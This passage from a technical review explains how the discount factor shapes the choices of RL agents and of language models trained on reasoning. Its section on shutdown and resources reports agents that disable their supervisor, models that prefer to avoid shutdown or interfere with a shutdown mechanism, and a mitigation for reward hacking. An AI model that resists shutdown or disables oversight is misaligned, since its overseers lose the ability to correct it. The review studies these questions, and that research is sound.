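Finding the agent's first action can be extremely hard, even in the simple case where γ is constant up to some step T and zero from then on. Gan and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given first action belongs to an equilibrium is EXPTIME-hard in this case, which means that the worst cases take time exponential in the length of the problem's description. The difficulty comes from writing T in binary, because a few dozen digits can represent a T in the billions, and the best first action may depend on the exact number of steps that remain. If T is small enough to count up to, the calculation is easy.

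## What is left of the sharp change when policies are approximate or learned

A switch point produces an abrupt change in behaviour only in an agent that always takes the best action, however small its advantage. Trained agents seldom do this. Many choose partly at random, which spreads the change over a range of discount factors. All of them rely on estimated values, and errors in those estimates move the change to a different discount factor.

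### Agents that choose partly at random

Under the common softmax rule, the agent takes an action of value q with probability proportional to exp(q/τ), where τ is the temperature. Near zero temperature it almost always takes the best action, and at a high temperature all actions are about equally likely.

In the shutdown example, being switched off is worth 0.6 per step and staying on is worth 0.2 + 0.7γ, both as weighted averages of the rewards. A softmax agent therefore stays on with probability

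1 / (1 + exp(−(0.7γ − 0.4)/τ)).

This probability is 1/2 at γ = 4/7, where the exact agent switches. It reaches 90 per cent where the exponential equals 1/9, which means 0.7γ − 0.4 = τ ln 9. At τ = 0.05, τ ln 9 is about 0.110, so γ is about 0.73. By symmetry, the probability is 10 per cent where 0.7γ − 0.4 = −0.110, so γ is about 0.41. Between γ = 0.57 and γ = 0.58, where the exact agent switches, the softmax agent's probability rises from 49.5 to 53 per cent.

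The range of γ over which the probability goes from 10 to 90 per cent has a width of about 4.4τ divided by the slope of the advantage, which is 0.7 here. Halving the temperature halves this width, but the change is continuous at any positive temperature. If the advantage is always small, softmax can hide a switch almost completely. Samuelson's technique B is never cheaper than A by more than 0.042, so a producer with τ = 0.05 uses B at most 70 per cent of the time, and this share rises and falls smoothly around γ = 0.58.

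Many learning algorithms apply softmax to the plain sum of discounted rewards, which is larger than the per-step average by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). At the same temperature, the range of γ then narrows to between 0.49 and 0.63. If the agent must spend ten steps in the on state, the range is only 0.944 to 0.947. A patient agent using softmax can therefore appear to change its behavior almost as abruptly as one that follows the exact optimal policy.

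Entropy regularisation adds a bonus for random choice to the training objective. *Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary Objectives* (2025) explains that this bonus discourages the learner from settling too early on fixed actions. The bonus changes the maximum in the Bellman equation to τ ln Σ exp(q/τ), where τ is the temperature and the sum is over actions. The maximum has a corner wherever two actions tie, but this function is smooth at any positive temperature, so the optimal values and probabilities change smoothly with γ and there are no switch points.

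The bonus also slightly favours keeping options open, whatever the agent's goal. If all three permanent states gave a reward of 0.9, choosing among them at random would add τ ln 3, or 0.055 on the per-step scale. The agent would then have an even chance of staying on at γ = 0.53 instead of 0.57.

Developers often train a system with random choices and then run it greedily, so that it always takes its most probable action. Running it greedily restores the sharp change. The softmax agent above, run this way, never stays on at γ = 0.57 and always stays on at γ = 0.58, although its softmax probabilities are nearly the same at both values.

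### Errors in the estimates

An error in the estimated advantage of one policy over another moves the discount factor at which the agent switches by about the error divided by the slope of the advantage. If the best permanent state gives a reward of 0.9, an agent that estimates it at 0.8 switches at γ = 0.67, and one that estimates it at 1.0 switches at γ = 0.5. A smaller error can erase a switch when the policies that tie there differ less in value at other discount factors. A producer who overestimates the cost of Samuelson's technique B by 1.1 per cent never uses it, so both switches disappear.

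Estimation errors also smooth the change when results are averaged over agents. Suppose many agents learn the shutdown example separately, and their estimates of the advantage have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each agent still jumps at a single γ, but the share of agents that stay on rises from 10 to 90 per cent as γ increases from about 0.48 to 0.66. A published curve averaged over training runs looks much the same whether every run changed smoothly or each one jumped at its own γ, so the individual runs are needed to distinguish the two cases.

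### Planning with a discount factor below the true one

Errors in a model or a value estimate matter more when the horizon is long, because they add up over more steps. This gives an agent a reason to plan with a discount factor γₚ below the γ that defines its task.

An early demonstration used the game of Tetris, where all cleared lines count equally and the natural discount factor is 1. Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, ran value iteration with approximate values. With γₚ between 0.84 and 0.88 it cleared a little more than 20,000 lines per game on average, and with γₚ = 1 about 4,000. They bounded the loss, in units of the largest reward, by

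(γ − γₚ)/((1 − γₚ)(1 − γ)) + 2γₚε/(1 − γₚ)³,

where ε measures the approximation error made in each round. The first term is the cost of being too impatient, and it vanishes when γₚ = γ. The second term is the cost of the errors and grows quickly with γₚ. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the sum is smallest at a γₚ of about 0.77.

Petrik and Scherrer did not think this bound fully explained their result, because its second term greatly overstates the errors when γₚ is near 1. Their other explanation was that a lower γₚ removes more error than reward, because a Tetris player clears a line about once every 2.5 moves, while the approximation makes an error on every move.

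Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, based their explanation on counting policies. They fixed the rewards and counted the policies that are optimal at a given γ for at least one choice of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, provided no state has two actions tied for the best immediate reward. As γ rises, the set can gain policies but not lose them. Unless the best immediate reward is the same in every state, the set contains at least qᵐ⁻² policies when γ is close enough to 1, where m is the number of states and q the number of actions in each. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 policies.

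The proof that the set never loses a policy uses a slowed-down version of a world. If a policy is optimal in the original world at γ = 0.5, the slow version keeps the state the same with probability 8/9 on each step, and the agent then collects the same reward again on the next step. Every policy is worth exactly five times as much in the slow world at γ = 0.9 as in the original at γ = 0.5, so the same policy is still optimal.

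This result is compatible with Turner's, in which the set of possible optimal policies is the same at every γ above 0. Turner fixes the transitions and varies the rewards, whereas Jiang and colleagues fix the rewards and vary the transitions, because their agent knows the rewards but has to estimate the transitions from data. With more candidate policies, it is more likely that one looks good only because of errors in the estimated transitions. A low γₚ leaves fewer candidates, so it works like a limit on the complexity of a statistical model.

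Their bound on the loss has the same first term as Petrik and Scherrer's. With n observations of every action in every state, it holds with probability 1 − δ, and the second term is

2/(1 − γₚ)² × √( ln(2mqN/δ) / 2n ),

where N is the number of policies that can be optimal at γₚ. More data shrinks this term, so the best γₚ should rise with n.

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random models with ten states and two actions, evaluating policies at γ = 0.99. For each model they drew 1,000 data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 short trajectories. For a typical model the loss was U-shaped in γₚ, with its minimum below 0.99. Averaged over all models, the best γₚ rose with the amount of data but stayed well below 0.99 even with 50 trajectories. Choosing γₚ by cross-validation did nearly as well as the best fixed value at each sample size.

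They left open whether N grows gradually with γ or jumps. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) estimated N by drawing random transitions until 5,000 draws produced no new optimal policy. N grew gradually, at approximately 11e^γ − 10. That curve rises from 1 to only about 20, far below 256, so random draws probably miss most of the policies that would be optimal under some special transition function.

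With this estimate, choosing γₚ by the bound gives γₚ = 0 for fewer than 50,000 samples and γₚ = γ for more than 900,000. The measured losses were U-shaped in γₚ with as few as five trajectories. The bound correctly predicts the direction of the effect but is too loose to use for choosing a discount factor.

Arumugam and colleagues obtained nearly the same pattern without changing γ, by planning for an agent that acts at random with a small probability ε. The policy of such an agent still changes sharply at a threshold value of γ. In the shutdown example with ε = 0.1, the chance of staying on jumps from 5 to 95 per cent. If the other permanent states give rewards of 0.5 and 0.3, the jump comes at γ = 0.6 instead of 0.57, because planning accounts for the agent sometimes picking the wrong permanent state.

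When the model is exact, the finiteness theorem implies that planning at a lower γₚ causes no loss if no switch point lies between γₚ and γ. A taxi driver who plans at 0.8 when the true discount factor is 0.99 loses nothing, yet the first term of the bound allows a loss of 95 times the largest reward. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (2016), looked for features of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) refined one of these features so that it becomes zero once γₚ exceeds the Blackwell threshold.

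In later experiments too, the best γₚ depended on how well the agent could learn. In *POMRL* (2022), it rose with more data and with better prior knowledge of the transitions. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) found that TD3, a widely used deep learning algorithm, broke down above γ = 0.99 on the paper's task. But in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026), every method did better at 0.999 than at 0.99 on long tasks with rare rewards. A trained agent's behaviour can therefore change with γ because the optimal policy changes or because the amount of learning error changes, and the theory of switch points covers only the first.

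### Language models trained with a discount

Developers have begun to use discounting to shorten language models' reasoning. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as one step. The reward for a correct answer is γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, and a wrong answer gets nothing. They do not discount a separate reward for correct formatting.

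When γ is close to 1, a policy that succeeds with probability p after L steps on average is worth about

p(1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)).

Ayoub and colleagues prove that in any finite set of policies, the Blackwell optimal ones have the highest accuracy and, among those, the shortest successful answers. At a lower γ, a less accurate policy can be worth more because its answers are shorter. Suppose a long answer is right 91 per cent of the time after 218 reasoning tokens, and a short one 90 per cent after 170. The long answer is worth more only if γ exceeds (0.90/0.91)^(1/48), or about 0.99977.

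Each problem has its own Blackwell threshold. Ayoub and colleagues define a critical discount factor as the largest of these thresholds over a finite set of problems. It is below 1 because the set is finite, and any γ above it preserves accuracy on every problem in the set. A new problem may have a higher threshold, so the guarantee does not extend to it. They also derive an upper bound for the threshold of a single problem, but it depends on the number of states, and here every possible sequence of tokens is a state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of length ten. In practice they choose γ by lowering it until training accuracy begins to fall.

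The researchers trained four models with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They penalized large updates, because a model trained with a strong discount can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. Discounted models produce fewer tokens, so the researchers sampled more answers from them where necessary to train the discounted and undiscounted versions on similar amounts of text. They trained and tested the two smaller models on school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH), with three training runs each. They trained the two larger models on another mathematics collection and tested them on four other sets.

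| Model | Test | Accuracy without and with discounting, % | Mean length without and with discounting, tokens | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1, 91.1 | 218, 170 | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9, 81.1 | 125, 109 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8, 64.6 | 491, 385 | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5, 24.8 | 328, 258 | 22% |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0, 61.0 | 1,134, 716 | 37% |
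| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0, 19.3 | 1,264, 800 | 37% |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5, 29.9 | 554, 318 | 43% |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9, 35.7 | 1,060, 708 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0, 59.5 | 737, 582 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0, 10.7 | 891, 700 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2, 27.4 | 522, 437 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1, 34.8 | 798, 684 | 14% |

Answers became shorter in every row, but the gains in accuracy are less certain. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's gain there amounts to fewer than two problems. The reported results also use, for each model and data set, the setting that gave the shortest answers while matching the undiscounted run's training accuracy, which makes equal accuracy more likely. Llama 3 solves only a quarter of MATH with or without discounting, so these models are far from the optimum that the theorem describes.

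Ayoub and colleagues also varied γ for a fifth model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K. Lower values reliably shortened the answers but could reduce accuracy. The theory doesn't predict a single sudden drop across the whole test, because each problem has its own switch points and averaging over problems smooths them out.

The same dependence appears in models that act over several turns. *GEM* (2025) trained a small Qwen3 model to guess a number between 1 and 50 from hints of "larger" or "smaller". With lower γ the model needed fewer turns, close to the paper's figure of 5.6 for binary search. *Learning to Explore* (2026) varied γ from 0.5 to 1.0, and the average number of steps rose with γ in every environment. With γ near 1 the agents explored far longer than they needed to, and the paper settled on 0.9. *ProCredit* (2026) calls the effect a length tax, because every extra turn delays all later rewards.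 At γ = 0.95, ten extra turns remove 40 per cent of the credit for a final success.

Only one of these recent sweeps describes a sharp change. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that also values information with one that counts only rewards. At γ = 0.9 the two behaved identically on a diagnosis task and a bandit task (a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs). At γ = 0.99 the information-seeking planner's success rates were higher by 7 and 22 percentage points. The paper calls the transition between 0.95 and 0.99 sharp, but it tested only four values of γ and none between these two, where the effective horizon grows from 20 to 100 steps. The results therefore cannot distinguish a jump from a steady rise.

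### Shutdown and resources

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the discount factor or training horizon and measured whether trained agents avoid shutdown or gather resources. The closest studies either compute optimal policies or vary something else.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) points to POWERplay, software that Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI built in 2022 to measure power in small grid worlds. Harris varied γ from 0.01 to 0.99. In a maze, an agent with γ = 0.01 has about equal power at every junction, while at 0.99 power concentrates in a few central cells. But Harris computed optimal policies for random goals, so the results describe perfect agents and don't show what training produces.

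*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) comes closer. A learning agent, the "child", can disable its supervisor, the "mother", and then collect its own reward without interruption. The child keeps the supervisor only if its reward for serving her, divided by its own reward, exceeds

γ³p/(1 − γ + γp),

where p is another parameter of the environment. The paper gives the threshold as 0.8165 in its training world, which is the value of the formula at γ = 0.95 and p = 0.5. With the same p it is 0.66 at γ = 0.9 and 0.96 at γ = 0.99. A child whose ratio is 0.8 should therefore keep its supervisor up to γ ≈ 0.945 and disable her above that.

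The simulation compares ways of training the child, not discount factors. At one reward setting, the child often disabled its supervisor in all five runs of each version labelled "STOP", while in the versions that used corrections the probability of this rounded to zero. The authors concede that the care they train into the child does not protect its supervisor.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes another approach, by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train agents in grid worlds to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Some cells hold buttons that postpone shutdown. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores for usefulness and for neutrality about length. If such neutrality held up, greater patience would give the agent no reason to switch towards pressing the buttons and staying on.

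Tests of shutdown avoidance in language models vary things other than the discount factor. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models with more training on human feedback expressed stronger preferences for avoiding shutdown, and Schlatter and colleagues observed in 2026 that some frontier models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

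*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that Turner and his colleagues only conjecture, without extended argument, that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### The discount factor in training and the patience of the trained system

In a decision process, γ is part of the agent's goal, but in training it sets how strongly a later reward reinforces an earlier action. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) remarks that the distinction between these roles has blurred, because developers lower γ to stabilise learning even when the task has no discounting. The trained policy maps situations to actions and need not contain γ.

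A learned policy may behave as if it were much more or less patient than its training discount factor implies. Tetris players trained with a discount factor of about 0.86 scored higher on the undiscounted count than those trained with a factor of 1, so less patient training produced better long-run play.

The gap can be deliberate. *MONA* (2025) proposes training with γ = 0, so that an agent has no incentive to spend several steps setting up a reward hack, an unintended way of scoring well. The reward also includes an overseer's approval, which can take the distant future into account. Suppose the overseer in the shutdown example scores each action by its long-run value at γ = 0.9, which is 0.83 for staying on and 0.6 for being switched off. The agent then learns to stay on, even though it is trained with γ = 0. If the overseer instead approves of shutdown, the agent learns to accept it.

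The time scale of discounting also matters for language models. A γ of 0.9998 for each reasoning token makes a model slightly prefer a shorter answer to the current question. It does not determine how the model weighs a benefit today against one next year, and the model could acquire that kind of preference from human writing, whatever its γ.

To find out how patient a trained system is, an observer has to offer it options with known rewards at different delays. The method of Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues then returns every γ at which the system's choices are optimal. If the system chooses partly at random or makes mistakes, there may be no such γ.
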